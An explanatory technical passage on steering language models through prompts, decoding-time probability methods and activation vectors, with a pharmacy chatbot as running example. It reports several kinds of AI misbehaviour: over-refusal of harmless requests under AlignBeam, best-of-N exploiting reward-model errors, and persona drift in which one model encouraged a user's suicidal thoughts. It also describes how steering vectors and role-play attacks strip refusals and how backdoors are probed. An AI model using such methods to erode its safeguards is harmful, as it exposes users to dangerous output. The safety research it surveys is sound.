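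The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI attributed both the May incident and an earlier one in February to unauthorised modifications, and that it has since published Grok's system prompts. All of this is xAI's own account, and Gizmodo called it a mystery who had made the May edit.

Prompts are attractive because they are quick to change, but this also let one person change a public product overnight. Even edits that look harmless can do damage. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmful additions to a prompt. It found a prompt with a few stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. The pharmacy should have a second person approve each change to the prompt, keep the old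 versions, and rerun its tests before releasing the new version to customers.

### What a long prompt costs

A prompt costs almost nothing to install, but the model has to process it again with every request. If the pharmacy's rules and examples come to 3,000 tokens, and its 10,000 monthly conversations average five requests each, the model processes 150 million prompt tokens a month. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $2 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the prompt alone costs $300 a month.

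Caching avoids most of this. The activations at each point in a text depend only on the tokens up to that point, so if two requests begin identically, the provider can store the results for the shared opening and reuse them. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store an opening and 0.05 times to reuse it. If p is the normal cost of processing the prompt once, n requests in quick succession cost

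without caching: n × p
with caching: 1.25p + 0.05p × (n − 1)

With caching, two requests cost 1.3p instead of 2p, so it saves money from the second request. A stored opening expires after five minutes unless another request uses it. If one request in twenty has to store the prompt again because of quiet periods, the pharmacy's monthly bill for the prompt falls from $300 to about $33.

Engineers can lose this saving without noticing. Sonnet 5.5 does not cache prompts shorter than 512 tokens, and the API returns no error when it skips one. The prompt must also match the cached text exactly from the first token. If the engineers put the current time at the top of the system message, every request stores a new copy instead of reusing an old one, and the bill rises to $375. Details that vary, such as the time or the customer's name, belong after the fixed text. Rewording the rules also forces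 a new copy, but for a prompt of this length that costs less than a cent.

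## Changing word probabilities during generation

Software with access to a model's next-token probabilities can change them directly just before it draws a token, whereas a prompt changes them only through the words the model reads. The pharmacy's rule about digits was a crude version of this, which lowered the probability of "200" and left "one" as the most likely continuation. Methods in this family replace the fixed rule with a trained estimate of how the text will continue. In late 2026 they mostly need an open-weight model, because customers can't change the probabilities at each step in the main hosted models.

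### What the software should sample from

Let x be a complete reply and a the property the engineers want, such as "states no dose". The frozen model supplies p(x), its probability of writing x, and an attribute model supplies p(a|x), the probability that x has the property. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(x|a) = p(x) × p(a|x) / p(a)

Since p(a) is the same for every reply, people usually write p(x|a) ∝ p(x)p(a|x), where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the attribute model is always certain and correct, p(a|x) is either 0 or 1. Replies with a dose then get probability zero, and the others keep the same relative probabilities as before.

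But the software has to choose each token before the reply exists. For a single token the rule becomes

p(next | text so far, a) ∝ p(next | text so far) × p(a | text so far + next)

The last factor is the chance that the finished reply will have the property, averaged over every way the model might continue. Nobody can compute that average exactly, and the methods below differ mainly in how they approximate it.

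### PPLM and its gradient steps

The method of Dathathri and colleagues, known as PPLM, approximates this by adjusting the model's activations before every token. They used GPT-2 with 345 million weights. For each token, the software does the following:

1. Run the model on the text so far. The model's stored activations for earlier tokens, the same kind that prompt caching reuses, are what the next steps will change.
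2. Compute log p(a|x) with the attribute model. For a topic, this is the log of the total probability that the next token is on a word list. For sentiment, it comes from a one-layer classifier.
3. Run a backward pass, which works out how each stored number would have to change to raise that value. This set of directions is the gradient. Move the stored activations a small step along it.
4. In the same step, also reduce the KL divergence between the new next-token distribution and the original, with a weight of 0.01.
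5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 between three and ten times, then run the model from the altered activations to get a new distribution, p_new.
6. Fuse it with the original, p_old, and draw the token from the result:

p(next) ∝ p_new^g × p_old^(1 − g), with g between 0.8 and 0.95

The KL term and the fusion keep the text readable. Without them, the activations drift towards producing strings that score well with the attribute model but are no longer language. This also happens at high strength even with both. With a science word list at ten times the usual strength, a passage that began "The potato, which scientists at the lab" then repeated the word "experiment" over and over. Altering the activations only for the first 20 tokens reduced the problem.

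Human annotators judged whether each sample had the intended topic or sentiment, and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. Reranking in this table means generating several samples and keeping the ones that the attribute model scores highest.

| Version | On topic | Fluency | Sentiment on target | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
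| Gradient steps only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

CTRL, a 1.6-billion-weight model trained to follow about 50 control codes, was on topic in 50.0% of samples and had the right sentiment in 76.7%. PPLM therefore roughly matched a specially trained model nearly five times the size of GPT-2, although CTRL's topic score comes from only 100 samples.

Reranking alone improved control of sentiment as much as the gradient steps did, but it hardly improved control of topic. About a third of GPT-2's unsteered samples were negative, so a few samples usually included one to select. Only 4% were about the military, so reranking often had no suitable sample to choose.

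The detoxification results were mixed. Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM with a toxicity classifier to steer the model away from text the classifier flagged. On strings optimised to provoke racist text, toxic output fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary openings that named a group of people, it fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later tested PPLM on a larger GPT-2 and found almost no difference. The test generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, using 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 alone and a random 1,000 of them for PPLM. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic was 52.0% without PPLM and 51.8% with it.

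PPLM is also slow, because each of its three to ten steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole language model. Liu and colleagues found that it took 25.39 seconds to generate 20 tokens, 270 times as long as GPT-2 alone.

### Successors that only multiply probabilities

Later methods leave the activations alone and multiply the model's probabilities by some estimate of the attribute. They need no backward passes.

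*GeDi* (2020) gets its estimate from a small language model with two modes, for example toxic and non-toxic. The software runs it in both modes and compares the probabilities they give to the same text. If the two modes are equally likely to begin with,

p(a | text) = p₊(text) / (p₊(text) + p₋(text))

where p₊ is the wanted mode. A language model scores its whole vocabulary in one pass, so two small passes give this estimate for every possible next token. The software then multiplies each token's probability by the estimate raised to a power. The setting that Liu and colleagues used for toxicity was 30, far more than Bayes' rule asks for. At that power, a token that leaves a 90% chance of clean text keeps only 4% of its weight.

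*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a classifier trained to predict whether the finished text will have a given property, whereas GeDi classifies the text so far. Yang and Klein cut finished texts off at every point and labelled each fragment by whether the full text had the property. At each step of generation, the software takes the model's 200 most probable tokens and multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's estimate of the property's probability if that token comes next. In the pharmacy example, such a classifier could lower the probability of "the usual dose is" before any number appears.

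Yang and Klein's hardest test was to complete 154 Shakespeare couplets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 and PPLM never succeeded, a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task succeeded in 21% of cases, and FUDGE in 44%. The checker was strict, since Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time. FUDGE used three classifiers and added their log-probabilities, which is correct only if the properties are independent given the text. Yang and Klein acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee that the text will have the desired property, because the classifier is an approximation and the software considers only 200 candidate tokens at each step.

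DExperts, the method of Liu, Sap and colleagues, uses two small language models instead of a classifier. They fine-tuned one, the expert, on wanted text and the other, the anti-expert, on unwanted text. The software adds the difference between their logits to the logits of the large model:

new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

This is the same as multiplying each probability by (p_expert / p_anti-expert)^α. In the pharmacy example, "200", "one" and "something" had logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose an expert trained on replies without doses gives them logits of 0, 0 and 2, and an anti-expert trained on replies with doses gives them 1, 1 and 0. With α = 1, the new logits are 1, 0 and 2, and the probabilities become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Unlike the digit rule, this also lowers the probability of "one", and "something your pharmacist can tell you" becomes the most likely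 continuation.

On the toxicity test, DExperts cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 52.0% to 12.8%, compared with 21.7% for GeDi and 36.0% for a GPT-2 further trained on clean web pages. DExperts also reduced fluency less than GeDi did, and it matched GeDi after three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments. An automatic classifier produced these toxicity scores, but people saw a smaller difference. When they compared pairs of continuations, they picked DExperts as less toxic only ten percentage points more often than plain GPT-2.

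### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the same arithmetic to instruction tuning. Their expert is a small tuned model, and their anti-expert is the same small model before tuning:

new logits = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

The difference in brackets is how tuning changed the small model, and the formula assumes that tuning would have changed the large one in much the same way. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. The last row of the table uses a different small expert, trained on code.

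| Test | 70B base | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| School mathematics | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Python functions | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap to the directly tuned model, averaged over five instruction-tuning scores. It transferred manner much better than skill, closing nearly all of the gap on open-ended instructions but only about half of it on mathematics. On code, the small expert scored 68.9 by itself, and adding the 70-billion-parameter model raised the score by less than two points. They suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised. Proxy-tuning beat direct tuning on misleading questions,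 perhaps because changing the large model's weights had removed some of its knowledge.

The costs per token are as follows.

| Method | Factor applied to each token's probability | Work per token |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | None: the software recomputes the distribution from altered activations | 3 to 10 forward and backward passes of the base model, plus a final forward pass |
| GeDi | p(a \| text + token)^ω | 1 base pass, 2 small passes |
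| FUDGE | p(finished text will have a) | 1 base pass, plus a small classifier on up to 200 candidates |
| DExperts | (p_expert / p_anti-expert)^α | 1 base pass, 2 small passes |
| Proxy-tuning | p_tuned / p_untuned | 1 base pass, 2 small passes |

In timings from 2021, generating 20 tokens took 0.094 seconds with GPT-2 alone, 0.276 with GeDi and 0.186 to 0.334 with DExperts, depending on the size of the experts. The relative increase in computation shrinks as the base model grows. Adding two 7-billion-parameter passes increases the arithmetic by about 20% for a 70-billion-parameter base model, but more than doubles it for a 13-billion-parameter one.

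Proxy-tuning needs all three models to share a vocabulary, because otherwise their logits refer to different tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting every model's token predictions into predictions of single bytes. This allowed a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model consistently did better than either the Llama base model or the small tuned model.

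### The target that training and decoding share

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the model's weights and uses a reward instead of an attribute. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why it still leads towards the same distribution as methods that change word probabilities during generation.

Write p for the starting model, q for the model after training, and r(x) for the reward of a complete reply. Training tries to maximise

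J(q) = average of r(x) under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

Now define a target distribution

π(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log π(x) − β log p(x) + β log Z

Substituting this into J, the terms in log p(x) cancel and leave

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ π)

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the best q is π. Setting r(x) = log p(a|x) and β = 1 turns π into p(x)p(a|x)/Z, the formula PPLM started from.

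Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has three possible replies to the parent. It states a dose with probability 0.6, declines curtly with probability 0.3, and declines politely and suggests asking a pharmacist with probability 0.1. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and β = 1.

| Reply | p | exp(r) | p × exp(r) | Divided by Z = 2.154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a dose | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
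| Declines curtly | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| Declines politely | 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, but a perfectly trained model, or a perfect decoder, would still state a dose 28% of the time. To get that below one in a thousand with these rewards, the engineers would have to lower β to about 0.23, which also raises the probability of the polite reply to 96%. Alternatively, they could forbid the dose by giving it a reward of minus infinity. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the reply with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that preventing it is the main purpose of the KL penalty.

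Korbak and colleagues describe training as variational inference, which searches for weights that produce a distribution close to the target π. They describe decoding as sampling from π without storing it in any weights, and count PPLM and discarding bad replies as examples. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same result to imitate reinforcement learning for agents whose weights users cannot change.

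The equivalence between training and decoding applies to the ideal result. In practice, training stops early and decoders approximate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score, for the same distance from the starting model, without improving true quality. The equivalence still helps distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the chosen one. Switching from decoding to training can help a method reach its target, but it doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong replies.

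### Why sampling from the target is hard

Computing Z exactly requires scoring every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 replies of 100 tokens. Software can avoid computing Z by drawing drafts from the base model and accepting each with probability exp((r(x) − highest reward)/β) until one is accepted. The accepted replies follow π exactly. In the example, this takes an average of 3.4 drafts per reply at β = 1 and about ten at β = 0.23. But if only one draft in a million were polite, sampling from a target made up almost entirely of polite replies would take about a million drafts per reply.

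The common shortcut is best-of-N, in which the software draws N replies, scores each with a reward model and returns the best. If 60% of drafts state a dose, 14 independent drafts will all state one less than once in a thousand times, so 14 drafts would meet the pharmacy's limit if the reward model were perfect.

Reward models aren't perfect, and a larger N exploits their mistakes. Suppose one draft in 200 says "two teaspoons", and the reward model misses the dose and gives this warm, specific reply the highest score of all. Best-of-N now fails if any draft contains the phrase, or if every draft states an ordinary dose:

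failure rate = 1 − 0.995^N + 0.6^N

| Drafts | Replies with a dose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% |
| 4 | 14.9% |
| 9 | 5.4% |
| 14 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |

The score of the chosen reply rises with every extra draft, while the true failure rate falls until the ninth draft and then rises. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, describe this over-optimisation as a known weakness of best-of-N. They propose comparing the drafts in pairs and choosing at random from a mixture that, according to the comparison model, no single draft beats by much. Their guarantee depends on the comparison model's error multiplied by how poorly the base model covers the possible replies. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this product by more than a constant factor, so more computation cannot make up for an inaccurate comparison model or for good replies that the base model almost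 never writes.

Better search can waste fewer drafts. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) generates a reply in blocks, scores several versions of each block and continues from the best. Its schedule samples more candidates for early blocks, for example six, then three, two and one. On harmful questions, GPT-4.1 rated the resulting Llama 3.1 8B replies above the model's ordinary ones 89% of the time, compared with 75% for best-of-N with the same budget. The schedule performed best in nearly every test across eight models and four tasks. The method works only if the reward model can judge an unfinished reply.

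### AlignBeam: refusals from another model

AlignBeam also focuses on the start of the reply. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed it for models that stopped refusing after fine-tuning on medicine or finance, or that never refused at all. The anchor is a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

1. At each step, the software takes the anchor's 50 most probable tokens, turns them into text and looks up the matching tokens in the main model's vocabulary.
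2. It averages the two models' probabilities for those tokens, with equal weight by default.
3. It keeps three candidate openings and extends each to six tokens this way.
4. The main model finishes all three alone.
5. A small judge model rates the results for harm, and the software returns the safest.

Across five models, the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. Any reply containing one of about twenty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", counted as a refusal. A classifier that checks whether replies are harmful gives a smaller gain, from 66.5% safe to 97.2%, partly because it counts incoherent text from the unsteered models as safe.

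Most of the mixing's effect comes from the first few tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, mixing the first three tokens raised refusals from 30.4% to 92.7%. Mixing so few tokens adds fairly little computation but leaves the rest of the reply unprotected. With six mixed tokens, a mathematics model would apologise and then answer the harmful question anyway. Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens for that model, and this became much less common but did not stop. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points on average, to 21.0%. The tests used single short prompts and included no attacks adapted to the method.

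AlignBeam also carries over the anchor's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% of a set of harmless requests without AlignBeam and 26% with it. A much simpler control, which forces every reply to start with a fixed opening, did almost as well. It refused 97.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29% of the harmless set, compared with 94.4% and 26% for AlignBeam.

On the same 8-billion-parameter model, the average time per answer rose from 3.3 seconds to 16.9. Finishing three candidates takes up most of that time. A faster setting, with one candidate and no judge, takes about twice the base time and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain. Chawla and colleagues report that proxy-tuning takes 4.9 to 5.4 times the base time, well above what two extra passes through small models would suggest, but they ran it with three candidates too. The pharmacy would face this delay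 on every reply, whereas training is mostly a one-off effort.

### Sampling for better reasoning, with no reward at all

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, removed the reward model and used the base model's own probabilities instead. They sample from the power distribution:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Z

Since p^α equals p × exp((α − 1) log p), it is the shared target with log p(x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). Sampling from it makes whole replies that were already likely much more likely. The idea comes from evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems mostly concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce.

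Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, which can give different results from sharpening the distribution over whole solutions. Suppose a solution can start with A, at probability 0.6, or B, at 0.4. After A there are six equally likely continuations, so each full solution has probability 0.1. After B there is only one, so that solution has probability 0.4. With α = 4, sharpening the first token's distribution alone gives A 84% of the time. Sharpening the distribution over whole solutions gives A a weight of 6 × 0.1⁴ and B a weight of 0.4⁴, so B is chosen 98% of the time. In general, the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones (*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, 2026).

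To sample from it, Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The software writes a draft, picks a position at random, has the model rewrite everything after it, and then decides whether to keep the new version. In the simplest form, it keeps the rewrite with probability

min(1, (p(new ending) / p(old ending))^(α − 1))

Over many rounds, the distribution of drafts approaches the power distribution. Karan and Du report that, without training or an external check, this method produced answers about as accurate as those from a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes more accurate.

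This rewriting takes time, and *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the original sampler as too slow to deploy. Its version generates many candidates in parallel, runs 7 to 40 times faster, and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only near tokens where the model's probability is spread over several options, because rewriting elsewhere usually reproduces the same text.

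*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) raises doubts about the accuracy gain. It retested the original sampler on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. On the 2025 problems, the sampler solved 13.75%, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for always taking the most probable token, which needs only one run. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10.00%, no better than ordinary sampling and slightly worse than the 11.11% for taking the most probable token. The share of answers that never reached a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. In this test, the sampler's many rewrites added little or no accuracy over taking the most probable token. But this was one small model on problems it mostly couldn't solve, so the original results may well hold for easier ones.

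Power sampling also doesn't help enforce a rule that the base model tends to break. Applied to the pharmacy's three replies with α = 4, it raises the probability of giving a dose from 60% to 94%.

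## Adding directions to the model's internal activations

Steering changes the activations from which the model computes its next-token distribution, whereas most of the methods that change word probabilities act after the model has computed that distribution. PPLM also changed activations, but it needed several backward passes for every token. Engineers compute a steering vector once, and applying it takes one addition per token at each steered layer. As with most of the earlier methods, the pharmacy would need an open-weight model.

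### From examples to a vector

The simplest steering vector, v, is a difference of means: the average activation on texts that show the wanted behaviour minus the average on texts that don't. The software adds it at one layer with strength α:

h' = h + αv

The texts usually come in pairs that differ as little as possible apart from the target behaviour. Engineers choose the layer and strength by trying several of each on examples not used to build the vector, and keep the combination that changes the behaviour without making the text worse.

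Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, examined a common version called contrastive activation addition. It uses pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but different answer letters, and the software records the model's activation at the letter. The topic and wording are the same in both prompts, so they cancel out when one activation is subtracted from the other.

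Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (4, 1) for the pharmacy's replies that decline to state a dose and (1, 3) for those that state one. Then v = (3, −2), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 1). Averaging removes differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but it keeps all systematic differences. If the declining replies are all shorter, adding v will also shorten replies.

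The best layer for adding a vector can differ between models. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built a vector that makes models answer in JSON, a structured data format. It worked best at layer 6 of Llama 3 8B, layer 15 of Gemma 7B and layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. For another vector, they tried strengths from 0 to 2 and settled on about 1.3, where the quality of ordinary answers matched the unsteered model's.

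A random direction is a useful baseline, because adding almost any direction strongly enough will change what a model writes. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, in 16 models. A direction taken from a published probe did no better than random ones. The paper also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

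### Learned vectors and gates

A learned vector is trained to produce the wanted behaviour, whereas computing v by subtraction includes no check that adding it will do so. The software adds a trial vector to the activations, measures the probability the model then gives the wanted replies, and uses the gradient to adjust the vector while the model's weights stay fixed. Heyman and Vandeputte tried a second objective, training the vector so that the steered activations match those that a successful prompt produces.

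Their measurements showed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A constant vector pushes equally on every token, so they added a gate:

h' = h + α × g(h) × v, where g(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here w·h is the result of multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Training sets w, b and v. If b = −1, a token with w·h = 0.4 gets no push, and one with w·h = 3 gets a push of 2αv. In the pharmacy's case, a gate might stay closed during "Thank you for getting in touch" and open at "the usual dose is".

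Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They adjusted each method's strength until a judge model rated the text 80 out of 100 for coherence, and then scored how strongly the text showed the trait. All four methods in the table steer a single layer.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
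| Learned from the wanted replies | 72.5 | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Learned from the prompt's activations | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Learned from the prompt's activations, with a gate | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

Learning a constant vector helped a great deal on the Llama models and slightly hurt on Qwen, whereas the gate helped on all three models. The gate mattered even more for formatting instructions. Phi-3-mini followed 11.9% of them when given neither the instruction nor any steering, 11.6% with a learned constant vector at one layer, and 62.8% with a gated one.

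Models already contain something like gated vectors. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation, which depends on the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. They report that these neurons' vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods, without additional training or labels.

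### Activation capping and the Assistant Axis

Activation capping also avoids pushing on every token, by intervening only when an activation leaves its normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) developed it for models that slip out of the helpful character their developers trained. In simulated conversations, models stayed in character when they helped with code or editing, but drifted when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

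To find a direction for this drift, Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies per character. A judge model labelled how fully each reply was in character. For each character, the researchers averaged the activations for fully and partly in-character replies separately, so some characters had two vectors. They also averaged the activations for the model answering as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is this ordinary average minus the average of the fully in-character vectors, so it is a difference of means over a very large set of contrasts.

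They also computed the direction along which the characters differed most from one another, without using information about which one was the Assistant. At the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, so the two directions are broadly similar.

Let v be the axis, scaled to length 1. The projection h·v is then the activation's position along the axis, with higher values closer to the Assistant. Capping sets a minimum, τ:

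if h·v < τ, then h' = h + (τ − h·v)v; otherwise h' = h

With τ = 5, an activation whose projection is 2 has 3v added to it, which raises its projection to 5, while an activation whose projection is 7 is unchanged. Adding a constant vector with α = 3 would raise the two projections to 5 and 10, changing the second activation even though it needed no correction.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. A good share of ordinary activations must therefore fall below this minimum, so capping probably acts more often than Anthropic suggests in its own summary of the work, where it calls the method "light-touch" and describes it as leaving most behaviour alone. Capping also has to be applied at several layers to be useful. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3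 70B's 80.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. Capping Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Cuts of that size from the uncapped rates would still leave between 26% and 44% of the prompts getting harmful answers.

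Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit might well be smaller on new prompts. They did not test any frontier models or models trained for long reasoning. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping on, the models still offered support but suggested contact with other people. This is encouraging, but there were only a few such conversations, and the user's messages were fixed in advance.

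Capping might help the pharmacy's assistant stay in character with a frightened parent, but it would not enforce the dosage rule, because the assistant can state a dose without breaking character.

### What ordinary vectors do to refusals

The Assistant Axis was meant to make models safer. Most vectors have some other purpose, and Li and colleagues tested whether these also affect safety. They took vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness and applied them to six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered, first without any attack and then with two simple attacks.

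On plain requests, steering usually moved the rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under attack, the increase often exceeded 30 points for some behaviours, and the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall 50. The average shift in Qwen2.5 14B, across all behaviours and steering strengths, was 3 points on plain requests and 21 and 16 points under the two attacks. Qwen2.5 3B moved by less than 4 points on average in every condition, so a test on a small model can badly understate the effect on a larger one.

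A vector's name poorly predicted its effect. Vectors for sycophancy and openness, unsurprisingly, generally made models answer more harmful requests. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems and one for opposing LGBTQ rights made them answer fewer, but the second also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

Xiong and colleagues studied vectors that a developer might add to make a product more helpful. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They built a second vector, for producing JSON, from 400 questions with and without a request for that format. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B and from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 8B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

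On 400 plain harmful requests, the compliance vector raised the share that Llama 3 8B answered from 2% to 38.5% (the paper's appendix gives 4% and 36%). That harm far outweighs the benefit of two fewer refusals per hundred harmless requests. The increase is unsurprising, because the vector is by construction the opposite of a refusal direction. The JSON vector's effect is more worrying, because a file format has no obvious connection to safety. It raised harmful answers by Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated attack, that model's rate of harmful answers was 77% unsteered, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

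On a second set of harmful requests, Xiong and colleagues measured refusals with two different judge models.

| Model | Judge | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | First | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Second | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | First | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Second | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | First | 85% | 53% | 70% |
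| Gemma 7B | Second | 90% | 68% | 85% |

Refusals fell in every row, but Llama 3 8B's unsteered refusal rate is 25% or 86% depending on the judge, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. With the second judge, the JSON vector's effect is only 3 to 5 points.

### Why a vector for one thing changes another

The first few tokens of the reply are part of the explanation. Xiong and colleagues found that the per-token KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models was largest at the start of the reply and then settled quickly. A model begins either a refusal or an answer in those opening tokens, and the rest of the reply tends to continue in the same way. AlignBeam uses the same fact for the opposite purpose, by mixing a safer model into the opening tokens.

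The way steering changes activations may also explain why attacks make its effect so much larger. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever a score w·h is above zero, where h is the activation. Adding αv to h changes the score by α(w·v). Say a harmful request scores 3, and the steering vector and an attack each lower the score by 2. Either one alone leaves the score at 1, so the model still refuses, but together they lower it to −1 and the model answers. A developer who tests the steered model only on requests without an attack would see no change in its refusals.

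This account requires the vector to overlap with whatever the model uses to refuse. Li and colleagues tested this by computing a refusal direction (the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones) and measuring each vector's cosine similarity with it. Under one of the attacks, vectors that pointed further away from the refusal direction made the model answer more harmful requests, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

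So a vector labelled "sycophancy" also carries some refusal. This conflicts with a simple picture behind much steering work, in which each direction stands for one concept, more strength gives more of that concept, and adding two directions gives both concepts. Hewitt (2026) tested this picture in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and trained a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks, each at a different strength. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

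One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, and that a difference of means might behave less strangely. Hewitt sees no reason to call such averages more natural and asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural". The experiment shows that the simple picture can fail on common language models, but not how often it fails for vectors that were not designed as counterexamples.

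Ordinary vectors also provide some evidence that changing α can require new tests, even if the vector stays the same. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to take on a character. When asked to be an economist, for example, Qwen generated a claim that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose, which is a different behaviour from role-play.

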